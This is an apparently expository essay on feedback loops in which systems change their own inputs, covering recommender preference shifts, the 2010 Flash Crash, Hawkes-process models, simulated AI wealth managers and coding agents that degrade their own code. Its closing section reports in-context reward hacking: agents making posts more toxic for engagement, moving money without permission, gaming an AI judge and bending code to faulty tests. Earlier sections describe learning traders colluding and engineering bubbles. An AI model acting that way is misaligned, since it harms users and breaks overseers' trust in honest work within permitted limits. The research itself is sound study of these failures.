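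In their terms, an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *hidden* if the training method cannot detect it, and *revealed* if the method can. A method that uses only the immediate reward should hide any incentive whose benefit comes later.

They tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
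|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1, so constant defection earns −0.5 a round and constant cooperation earns 0. Cooperation represents giving up some reward now to change the environment. A learner meant to consider only the current round should defect, so it fails the test if it learns to cooperate.

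Learners given ordinary short-sighted training almost always passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although each learner was still trained only on its immediate reward. The copying step compared learners after several rounds, when those that had cooperated were benefiting from it.

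Cooperation spread even when copying took place after every round. A learner that cooperates in one round probably cooperated in the round before, so it tends to receive the higher reward. The same correlation biased a simple method that has no population and estimates the average reward of each move. Because this method usually repeats its last move, it mostly compares constant cooperation with constant defection, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

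The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step, so when one learner gives up immediate reward, another gets the later benefit. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training, but cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and copying after every round.

They also built a toy news recommender in which showing an article always increased the reader's interest in its topic, and readers used the service more when the top article interested them more. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training produced more accurate predictions sooner, changed readers' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of readers faster. Typically only one type of reader remained after a few hundred steps. When the two methods were equally accurate, population-based training caused more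 change only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker learners could not exploit the incentive.

Context swapping did not work well in the news recommender. One likely reason is that readers change regardless of what the system is optimizing for. Swapping removes a learner's reward for changing readers, but it doesn't stop them from changing.

An assessment should consider how developers select a model as well as its training objective, because either can create an incentive to change what users want. If a company tries several versions of a recommender that optimizes only for immediate results and keeps the one with the most clicks after three months, it is also selecting for changes in users that take three months to increase clicks.

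### Estimating the shift before release

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict how a new recommender would change its users before anyone deploys it. The method trains a model on logs of what earlier systems showed users and what the users chose. From a user's history, the model estimates current preferences and predicts the next choice. To simulate the user's future under the new recommender, the method adds each predicted choice to the history as if it were real and runs the model again.

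The developer then needs a standard for which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues use two reference points, the preferences users started with and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. They score the items users chose by how much the users would have valued those items under each set of preferences, and they can add these scores to the training objective to penalize unwanted shifts.

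The researchers tested the idea on simulated users because they could check the estimates against true preferences only in a simulation. They designed these users to become more predictable, and so easier to engage, when they held certain preferences. The table gives the average total value of what users chose.

| Recommender | By the preferences it produced | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
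|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender shifted users toward preferences that were easy to satisfy, and what they then chose had almost no value by their original preferences. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Even the recommender that optimized only for immediate engagement noticeably shifted its users' preferences, so training for short-term engagement does not guarantee that preferences will stay the same.

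Carroll and colleagues calculated these scores using the simulation's true rules for how preferences change. When they used their learned model instead, the penalised long-term recommender still scored higher than the unpenalised one. But the unpenalised one's estimated scores were 1.28 by initial preferences and 2.05 by preferences under random recommendations, compared with true scores of −0.08 and −1.09. Estimates like these could help a developer choose between two designs, but they are too inaccurate to support a numerical claim about either.

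### Bots that replay real viewing histories

Simulation results depend on assumptions about how users behave. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) studied a real platform by building automated YouTube accounts that replayed real people's viewing histories. They drew these from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022, and deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right channels.

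For each of 125 people, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had watched. The other three followed fixed rules, such as always playing the top sidebar suggestion or picking at random from the homepage. With repetitions, this gave 1,304 sequences of 120 videos.

The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the people had chosen. On a scale where 0 is neutral, the baseline gap in Hosseinmardi and colleagues' regression was 0.029 for the top sidebar suggestion and 0.047 for the homepage. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so it would be roughly 0.2 for someone whose first 60 videos were all far-right. The gap hardly changed over the second 60 videos, and there was no sign that recommendations were leading the bots to ever more extreme material.

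A second experiment measured how long past viewing affects recommendations. After bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the history was 30 or 120 videos long. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after a long history. A tester could therefore treat two stretches of sidebar recommendations as nearly independent if enough moderate viewing separated them, but could not safely do the same for the homepage.

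Because bots have no opinions to change, the study measures how the recommender responds to a viewer but not how its recommendations affect the viewer. The viewing histories came from people who had already been using YouTube, so the preferences the study treats as their own may include the effects of years of earlier recommendations.

### Experiments on people

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with a total of 8,883 participants on a website that resembled YouTube. In three experiments, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each new one from four real YouTube recommendations. For some participants, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video and two took the other side. For the rest, three took the same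 side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

The slanted menu raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. Choosing at random from the slanted menu would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so the menu alone could account for changes of this size.

Participants' attitudes hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experiments could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04, and nearly all the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions, both in the third experiment, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who began with a conservative video. In the fourth, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level, and attitudes did not detectably differ between the two sequences.

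Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) ran a longer test on a real platform in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for about seven weeks. The chronological feed shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on made opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, the share who thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable was 5.5 percentage points higher. The switch also made people less likely to cut back on X, which is modest field evidence that a feed affects who remains. Of those switched to the algorithm, 82.1% used X at least as much as before, compared with 76.8% of those who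 stayed on the chronological feed.

Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the change in opinions. The estimated effect was 0.017 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero, even though this half of the experiment had about three times as many participants. The algorithm had led its new users to follow more conservative activists, and people generally kept following the accounts they had found, which may explain why the change persisted. After the seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not.

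People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in unmeasured ways. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match in age, education and other characteristics, and the asymmetry remained, but they do not rule out differences in personality.

The asymmetry means that restoring an old version of a system may not restore the old operational profile. It also affects how to interpret a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, which replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and detected no political effect. The result is weaker evidence that the algorithm had no effect, because the experiment tested only its removal, after it had had years to influence whom people followed.

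### Could short studies miss a slow loop?

Defenders of the more worrying simulations can reply that 23 minutes, or even seven weeks, is too short a test. Arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose each viewing session shifts someone's attitude by 0.001 on the scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues could not have detected so small an effect. The smallest detectable effect shrinks only with the square root of the number of participants, so they would have needed at least 400 times as many people. If the shifts added up, 100 sessions would move the person by 0.1, which is more than any effect they measured.

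But if a tenth of the accumulated shift faded between sessions, the total would never exceed 0.01. How long an effect lasts therefore matters as much as its initial size, and a study of a single session provides almost no evidence of how long it lasts. The X study found no effect on partisanship or on hostility between parties, but the University of St.Gallen, where one of the study's researchers works, notes that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows.

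The reply can be tested once someone names what is supposed to accumulate. On X it was the list of accounts a user followed, which researchers could observe directly and which persisted after the feed changed. YouTube's sidebar, by contrast, retained little of a bot's history after 30 videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also cite studies that tracked real users for many months and found that, on average, their viewing of radical videos did not increase. Those studies could not show what people would have watched without recommendations, but they make a strong, general drift towards extremes on YouTube hard to believe.

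The field evidence therefore supports a feedback loop that works through what the system offers and whom users follow much better than it supports tastes that keep shifting on their own. None of these experiments measured a failure rate, and all of them concern politics, where opinions may be unusually firm. Tastes in music or shopping might change more easily.

### Failure when preferences move

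All this assumes that an assessor can recognise a failure. If a recommendation fails when the user would not value it, the verdict depends on preferences, and the system may have changed them. The pfd formula then needs to state which preferences, u, serve as the standard:

pfd(f, u) = Σ P_f(x) · fail_f(x, u)

Judging a recommender by its users' current preferences is easiest, because current clicks and ratings reflect them, but it lets a system succeed by changing its users. The long-term recommender in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues was the best of the three in the table by this standard and the worst by the other two. More data about the same users would not resolve the disagreement, because the standards define success differently.

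A recommender cannot change the preferences its users started with, but if it were judged by them, introducing someone to jazz that they come to love would count as a failure. A system that took initial preferences as its only goal would try to keep everyone's tastes exactly as they were. Krueger and colleagues likewise do not want to stop good arguments or evidence from changing people's minds.

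Carroll and colleagues' other standard, the preferences people would have developed under random recommendations, allows for some natural change. But a random feed also influences people, and in Carroll and colleagues' simulation it moved users towards the region opposite the one engagement-maximising systems favoured. On a real platform, this standard depends on a model that no one can fully check, because nobody can observe how the same person would have developed under a different feed. They intend the standard as a cautious warning sign and accept that it will sometimes penalise harmless changes.

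Some failures do not depend on what the user has come to like, such as recommending a video from a channel the user has blocked or showing a violent film to a young child. An assessor can write a fixed test for these failures in advance and count violations, and only the mix of demands still depends on the system.

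## Trading systems that move the prices they read

A trading program can take less than a second to change the price it reads, whereas a recommender system may need months to change what its users want, if it does so at all. When the trading program sells, it uses up some of the waiting offers to buy, and the price falls. Other programs watching the price may then sell too, which lowers it further, and the first program reads that lower price.

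For a trading program, a demand might be one instruction to buy or sell a given amount, and a failure might be a sale far below any reasonable price. The operational profile includes prices and trading volumes that the program's own orders help produce.

### How far an order moves the price

The price move that a large order causes tends to grow with the square root of the order's size. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, uses this version of the rule:

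price move = daily volatility × √(order size / daily trading volume)

If a share's price typically moves by 2% a day, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves it by about 0.2%, and an order four times as large moves it by about 0.4%.

Developers often test trading programs on recorded prices, which do not react to the program's orders. For one small user the error may be negligible. For example, an order for 0.01% of the day's volume might move a share's price by only 0.02%. But if 10,000 customers use the program and it places that order for all of them at once, the price would move by about 2%, making the error 100 times as large.

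### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell a further 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the official report by staff of the two American market regulators, the CFTC and SEC (2010). The fall began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was then worth roughly $50,000. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) later studied every trade in that market, account by account, in *The Flash Crash*.

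At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. The official report does not name the company, but CNNMoney (2010) noted that other outlets had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. Waddell & Reed said it had not meant to disrupt the market.

The company used a program that targeted a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

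Over the previous three days, volume had averaged just under 99 contracts a second. At that pace, the program would have sold about nine contracts a second under the rule and finished in about two hours and 20 minutes. Instead, it sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, roughly five times as fast, because volume had risen sharply and the rule tied the speed of selling to volume.

Some of that volume came from buyers who soon resold. High-frequency traders and slower market makers earn money by buying and selling without holding much for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the two groups' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they must have resold most of what they bought. Each resale added to the volume that the selling program measured. For example, if each contract the program sold were resold five times, that would add six contracts to the volume,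 and the program would then sell another 0.54. With just over ten resales per contract, the program would sell one more contract for each one it sold.

By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of that morning's number. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. After trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price stabilised and soon began to recover.

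Individual shares kept falling for longer. Many small investors had placed *stop-loss orders*, which sell automatically once the price drops to a set level. Falling prices triggered these orders, which found few buyers and pushed prices down further. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were priced at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop.

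The selling program followed its instructions, so a test that compared its orders with its rule would have passed it, even on that day. Kirilenko and colleagues also found no significant change, as prices fell, in how high-frequency traders' holdings moved with the price, although the market makers' pattern did change. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the study, concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. These traders' normal behaviour over the previous three days was therefore poor evidence of how the same behaviour would affect a market with few buyers.

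### When self-exciting events have a stable rate

A *Hawkes process*, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971, is a model of events that trigger further events. The events here might be price changes. Some arrive from outside at a constant rate μ, for example because of news. Each event, whatever its cause, then temporarily raises the rate of further events:

rate at time t = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

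The sum runs over all earlier events, tᵢ is the time of event i, and φ describes how an event's influence fades over time. The area under φ is the *branching ratio* n, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers.

One outside event triggers n others on average, these trigger n² more, and so on. If n is below 1, the whole family has an average size of

1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n)

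and the long-run event rate is μ/(1 − n). With one outside event a minute, the long-run rate is 2 events a minute when n = 0.5, 10 when n = 0.9 and 100 when n = 0.99. When n is above 1, families can grow without limit and the process has no finite steady rate. (It has none at n = 1 either, as long as outside events keep arriving.)

For this kind of loop, a single number, n, determines whether a stable rate exists, much as the existence of a stationary distribution did for the customer-service assistant. When n is near 1, it must be estimated very accurately, because an assessor who estimated it as 0.98 when it was really 0.99 would predict half the true event rate.

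Researchers who fitted the model to the E-mini disagreed about how close the market was to n = 1. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012), Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette estimated that n rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 from 2007 onwards, a rise that coincided with the spread of automated trading. In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013), Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud found n close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011. They argued that automation had made the reactions faster without making the market more self-exciting.

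Much of the disagreement over n, the average number of events that each event directly triggers, is about how long an event's influence lasts. Filimonov and Sornette fitted short stretches of trading and assumed that this influence faded exponentially. Hardiman and colleagues allowed it to fade much more slowly, over as long as a million seconds (more than 11 days). Fitting short stretches misclassifies late reactions as outside events. If the true n were 0.99 but only 70% of the triggered events arrived within the stretch, the estimate would be about 0.69.

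Filimonov and Sornette argued in a later reply that long memory creates the opposite problem. A change in the rate of outside events can appear in the fitted model as self-excitement. They showed that data in which no event triggers another can produce an estimate near 1.

A simple calculation shows how. In a Hawkes process, the variance of the number of events in a long window is the mean divided by (1 − n)², which gives

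n = 1 − √(mean/variance)

Suppose quiet and busy spells are equally common, with outside events arriving at 50 a minute in quiet spells and 150 a minute in busy ones. No event triggers another, so the true n is 0. One-minute counts have a mean of 100 and a variance of 2,600, so the formula gives n = 0.80. With ten-minute counts, it gives 0.94.

Both biases are real, and trading does speed up and slow down during the day for ordinary reasons. An assessor who needed n for a reliability claim would therefore have to consider the whole disputed range. At n = 0.7 an outside event leads to 3.3 events in all, and at n = 0.99 it leads to 100. The model also assumes that n stays constant, which is doubtful when almost all the buyers leave in one afternoon.

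### Equal rates, different bursts

Even a well-measured failure rate leaves out how long the bad periods last. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, compares two markets that look the same by most of the measures regulators watch. In each period the price change is

rₜ = β · (sign of rₜ₋₁) + news

where the sign is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall. If β is positive, traders follow the last move. If it is negative, they trade against it. Two markets with β of the same size but opposite sign have equal volatility, equal trading volume and the same frequency of losses of any given size.

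But losses cluster more in a market where traders follow the last move than in one where they trade against it. If β is as large as the standard deviation of the news, a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods on average in the first market and 1.2 in the second. An investor who can survive two bad periods in a row but not six would be much safer in the second. Spacecraft designers also had to consider whether failures came in short or long bursts.

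A regulator can tell the markets apart by counting how often two successive moves have the same sign. In this example, the signs match 84% of the time in the first market and 16% in the second. Weak feedback is much harder to detect. If β is a tenth of the news, Aldridge's guarantee of at most a 1% chance of error requires about 4,100 periods, or roughly 16 years of daily prices.

Testing a trading program by its own losses can be misleading about its effect on the market. Aldridge's trend-follower sells half of a full position after each fall, so its own bad spells never last more than two periods, but adding more such traders makes the market's bad spells longer.

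In the same work, the loop has more than one possible long-run pattern. Market makers, who earn money from each trade, absorb some of the trend followers' orders, but they all leave once trend-following capital passes a threshold. They return only after it has fallen well below that threshold. When capital is between the exit and return levels, the market may be calm or fragile, depending on its history.

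### Traders that learn

The effects described so far could occur with programs that follow fixed rules. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated informed speculators that learned by trial and error which trades were profitable. The programs earned more than they would have under competition, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate.

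Goldstein (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. When there is little random trading, the programs learn *price-trigger strategies*. Each trades cautiously to keep the price from revealing its information, and a price that suggests one of them has traded too aggressively sets off a period of aggressive trading that costs them all money. When there is a lot of random trading, the cause is a learning error. The programs drop an aggressive strategy after it loses money a few times by bad luck and never retry it, as happened with documentaries in the recommender example. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both make it harder to trade without moving the price and make prices less informative.

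A developer who tested one of these programs alone on recorded prices would not find the collusion, because it exists only when several programs react to one another.

In the three researchers' later work, the programs can plan. The model in Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* includes trend-followers, investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. A program that accounts for how today's trade affects tomorrow's prices can exploit these investors. Several such programs buy together, the trend-followers push the price up further, and the programs then sell together at the higher price. According to Goldstein, this produces bubbles and crash-like reversals.

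A trading program of this kind profits by changing the prices it reads. In the work of Krueger and colleagues, short-sighted training usually kept learners from acting on the incentive to change their own inputs, but planning is meant to find it. If a trading program that plans ahead created a bubble, its owner might therefore judge it very successful while a regulator judged it a failure.

Trading programs can change the prices they read even if nobody retrains them, and retraining adds a slower feedback loop. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) simulates a market in which stronger forecasting programs enter and change prices, which then become part of the history that every program reads. In one calculation, the precision with which prices reveal investors' private information fell from 2.47 to 2.26 when the stronger programs arrived, and to 2.07 after investors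 retrained. In one example, much of the additional loss came from investors who had kept their weaker programs and only refitted them to the new prices.

Shimao also checked whether neural networks settled after repeated retraining. Several of the models' coefficients stabilised when every round reused the same random market disturbances, but they kept drifting with fresh data. An assessor who reused one simulated history to save time could wrongly conclude that retraining had converged.

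### A simulated market with AI wealth managers

Kohli simulates AI agents that manage the savings of many clients. Some agents cut a client's investments when markets become volatile, and others do so when the client has lost 15%. Each rule protects the individual client, but if many agents sell at once, they add to the volatility and losses that trigger selling.

In the simplest version, a price change is proportional to the amount sold. An initial fall of size Δp₀ triggers selling that causes a further fall of κΔp₀, and the total is

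Δp₀ / (1 − κ)

This is the same series as in the Hawkes process, with price falls in place of events. The *loop gain* κ grows with the agents' share of the market, and at a critical share κ reaches 1 and the total fall is no longer finite. At κ = 0.5 the market falls twice as far as it would without the agents, and at κ = 0.95 it falls 20 times as far.

Under the square-root rule, each additional sale moves the price less than the one before, which limits cascades. Kohli found no critical share within the range of market shares covered by the main simulations. Even when price changes were proportional to sales, all agents used the protective rules, and the agents held 20% of the market, the estimated loop gain was only 0.06.

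The agents still made severe falls worse. The table shows the fall attributable to them that occurred in the worst 1% of five-day periods.

| Agents' share of the market | Fall caused by agents |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.62% |
| 5% | 1.41% |
| 15% | 2.16% |

Annual volatility hardly changed, rising from 19.5% without agents to 19.7% when they had a 15% share of the market, so a regulator watching volatility would have missed the effect. When Kohli replayed real share prices from past crises and gave the agents 10% of the market, they deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points. They made the 2008 low slightly shallower because they had sold early and bought back before the bottom.

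Using more AI providers did not reduce these falls. Differences between models mostly affect which shares the agents choose, whereas the falls come from protective rules that trigger at the same time. Giving clients different thresholds, spreading sales over five days and limiting the agents' trading on extreme days reduced the worst falls by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients.

*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) reports a different effect of the square-root rule. There, one learning institution trades with 20,000 small investors and produces a self-sustaining price cycle, which disappears if price changes are proportional to order size. The two results may be compatible. A square-root curve is steep near zero and flatter further out, so it can amplify small imbalances while damping large ones.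 Prices in such a market might neither settle nor diverge. The average failure rate could be stable, but the result of a short test would depend on which part of the cycle it covered.

All the results about learning traders and AI wealth managers come from theory or simulation. Kohli's agents follow programmed rules. The estimate of how similar their views are came from real language models, but Kohli notes that data on the trades of such agents do not yet exist at scale. The Flash Crash is an observed event, but the selling program in it did not learn.

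### The Bank of England's position

The Bank of England expressed growing concern in its public statements during 2026. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reported that Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time. Hall also mentioned herding as a possible future risk.

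In a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, described AI capabilities as accelerating and said she expected further surprises. According to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, Breeden warned that agents which respond alike to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress", and that it was unrealistic to expect a human to approve every action.

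On 11 November 2026 Hall gave a speech that the Bank of England lists as *Principals and Agents*. Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee's assessment that month also considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information.

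These warnings are about what could happen, and they largely match the simulation results. The Hong Kong outlet 信報財經新聞 (2026) reports in *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* that the Bank is also studying, with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank, whether AI agents herd and whether authorities should have circuit breakers or emergency stops for a crash caused by faulty models.

### Circuit breakers

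A *circuit breaker* stops or limits trading when prices move too far. The safeguard that paused the E-mini in 2010 activates when a chain of stop-loss orders would move the price more than six index points. During the pause, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trades occur. An auction then sets a new starting price. The pause keeps each sale from immediately triggering the next and gives buyers time to arrive.

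The E-mini's recovery after the five-second pause is encouraging evidence that the pause helped. The selling program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when the pause began, so the recovery did not depend on the order ending. But this is one event, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the pause. The pause also did not stop individual shares from falling.

A circuit breaker can also make people trade earlier, because someone who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it starts. Those sales push the price closer to the level that triggers the halt. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam (1994) described this possibility, often called the *magnet effect*, in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*.

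China's experience in January 2016 is consistent with the magnet effect. A new rule stopped share trading for 15 minutes when the main index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day when it moved 7%. On both 4 and 7 January, the index fell 5%, trading stopped, and within minutes of the restart the index was down 7%. The regulator suspended the rule after four trading days. Having two thresholds so close together gave investors a strong reason to sell before the second halt, but the episode does not show how large the magnet effect was, because bad economic news might have caused much of the fall anyway.

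Kohli's simulated breaker limits the agents' trades instead of stopping the market. The strictest version, which allows agents at most 5% of daily volume once their trading exceeds 10%, reduced the worst falls by 59%, but it was in force on 54% of days, so it worked more as a permanent restriction than as an emergency measure. A looser version, combined with varied thresholds and slower selling, was needed on only 0.7% of days. Kohli's agents do not anticipate the breaker, so these simulations cannot show whether real traders would rush to sell before it took effect.

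In theory, a circuit breaker can keep the event rate finite in a loop where it would otherwise grow without limit. Suppose a Hawkes process has a branching ratio above 1, but a halt ends every family of events after at most 1,000. The long-run rate can then be no more than 1,000μ. This limit holds only if the halt also erases the influence of all earlier events, making it a renewal point. After a real halt, traders still have the same losses and unsold shares, and on 7 January 2016 many Chinese investors resumed selling as soon as they could.

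## AI agents that change the environment they work in

A trading program affects its own inputs mainly by moving prices. An AI agent reads and writes text, edits files, runs programs and exchanges messages, so its output can return to it as input in more ways, some within seconds and others after years.

### How an agent's output returns as input

| Channel | Example | How long the effect can last |
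|---|---|---|
| Context and memory | The agent rereads its earlier steps and any notes it kept | Until the session ends, or longer if it saves notes |
| Files and code | The agent edits a program that it has to extend later | Until somebody rewrites the program |
| Other agents | The agent posts a solution that its teammates copy | As long as anyone builds on the copies |
| People | Reviewers check the agent's work less closely after a good month | Months or years |
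| Training data | The agent publishes code that a developer collects to train a later model | Several generations of models |

A tester who clears the agent's context and restores its files still cannot reset what colleagues expect of the agent or what a later model has learned from its code.

In Littlewood and Strigini's broad sense of "input", each demand on an agent consists of a user's request plus the state of everything the agent works with. The agent's own past work partly determines that state.

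### A shortcut on the first day

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to write a program that searches source code, and adds requirements each day for five days. The requirements come from a problem in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of how well agents extend their own code.

On Monday the program has to search only Python files. The agent chooses the quickest solution, which is to write rules about Python straight into the main search function, and the program passes its tests.

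On Tuesday the company wants JavaScript and C++ as well. Monday's code didn't keep each language's rules separate, so the agent can't just add two more sets. It has to either rewrite the search function or copy it for each new language, and it copies because that is quicker. On Wednesday the program must match code by its structure as well as its text, so the agent makes the same change in all three copies. On Thursday it adds automatic corrections, again in three places, and leaves a bug in one of them. On Friday the company asks for Go, Rust and Java, and the agent has to double the number of languages in a program that is already hard to change.

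Suppose a company sends a coding agent one request a day from Monday to Friday. On Monday the agent takes a shortcut that makes the program harder to extend, and on Friday it has to add three languages to that program. The agent's own work made Friday's demand harder, even though the demand profile would look exogenous in a log of requests, since the company would have sent the same five to a more careful agent. A tester who counts each day as a separate demand will record Monday as a success, although Monday's shortcut caused much of Friday's trouble. Counting the whole week as one demand avoids this mistake.

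*SlopCodeBench* contains 36 such problems, divided into 196 stages. Each stage begins with a new conversation, so earlier stages can affect later ones only through the files that carry over. None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested got through every stage of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of stages. That measure is strict because it includes the tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. On a more lenient measure, which counts only the main features required at each new stage, the pass rate still fell from 64.6% to 35.5% as the problems progressed.

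The code also became harder to work with. In 77% of runs, the program's complexity became more concentrated in its most complicated functions. The same happened in 53% of the 473 public software projects that Orlanski and colleagues used for comparison. In one run, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, with near-identical code for each of seven options.

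Some of the fall in pass rates may be because later requests are harder. An experimenter could separate this effect from that of the agent's own earlier changes by giving some agents a clean program at the start of each stage.

Orlanski and colleagues also tried telling agents to avoid bloated code. This lowered the concentration of complexity by 34 to 58% for three OpenAI models. But the code usually kept deteriorating at about the same rate, and the agents fully passed slightly fewer stages.

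### Errors that stay in the context

Long tasks often fail even without feedback. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. This probability falls to one half at

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

which is 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999. An assessor who knows p can calculate the failure rate for a task of any length. With feedback, p itself depends on how the earlier steps went.

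*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested for this dependence. The researchers gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The researchers then replaced some of the model's past answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy at the 100th turn. Accuracy fell as they put more errors into the history, and larger models were still affected. Since the researchers set the error rate, the errors in the history must have caused the drop. In Salako and Zhao's model of dependent tests, this corresponds to the chance that a failure follows a failure (λ) being larger than the probability of failure on demand (pfd).

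Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every previous answer was wrong. This loop may therefore matter much less for agents that reason before each step.

Sinha and colleagues found that deleting earlier turns also helped the models that did not reason first. By contrast, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), a study of 10,664 runs with nine older models, found that shortening the context made success fall faster as tasks grew longer. The two results may be compatible, because a context holds both an agent's mistakes and the intermediate results it needs for the next step. Adding to a running total requires little more than the last answer, so deleting the rest in Sinha and colleagues' task removed almost nothing the models needed.

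Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. This is weaker evidence that errors cause further errors, because in a task such as tracking account balances, one wrong entry can make every later balance wrong even if the agent handles the later steps properly.

Information that a model repeatedly writes and rereads seems especially fragile. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested models that kept a written counter while processing a series of items. Extra blocks of text in the context reduced the accuracy of the counter far more than accuracy on the individual items.

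### In-context reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task well. It is best known as a training problem, but a model whose weights no longer change can also do it while in use. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues had an agent write social media posts, compare how engaging they were, and write new ones based on the results. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic. In another experiment, an agent that lacked the funds to pay an invoice got an error message and moved money from elsewhere without permission.

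This resembles the auto-induced distributional shift of recommender systems, except that the agent adapts through its context while its weights stay the same. A test that stopped after the first post or payment attempt would have missed both problems. Pan and colleagues recommended testing agents over more rounds of feedback.

Other researchers have found the same pattern elsewhere. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which one model repeatedly revised its output to satisfy another model acting as judge. The judge's scores kept rising while the true quality fell. *COBALT* (2026) gave models feedback from incorrect tests and let them change their code but not the tests. Even recent models often changed their code to fit the incorrect feedback.

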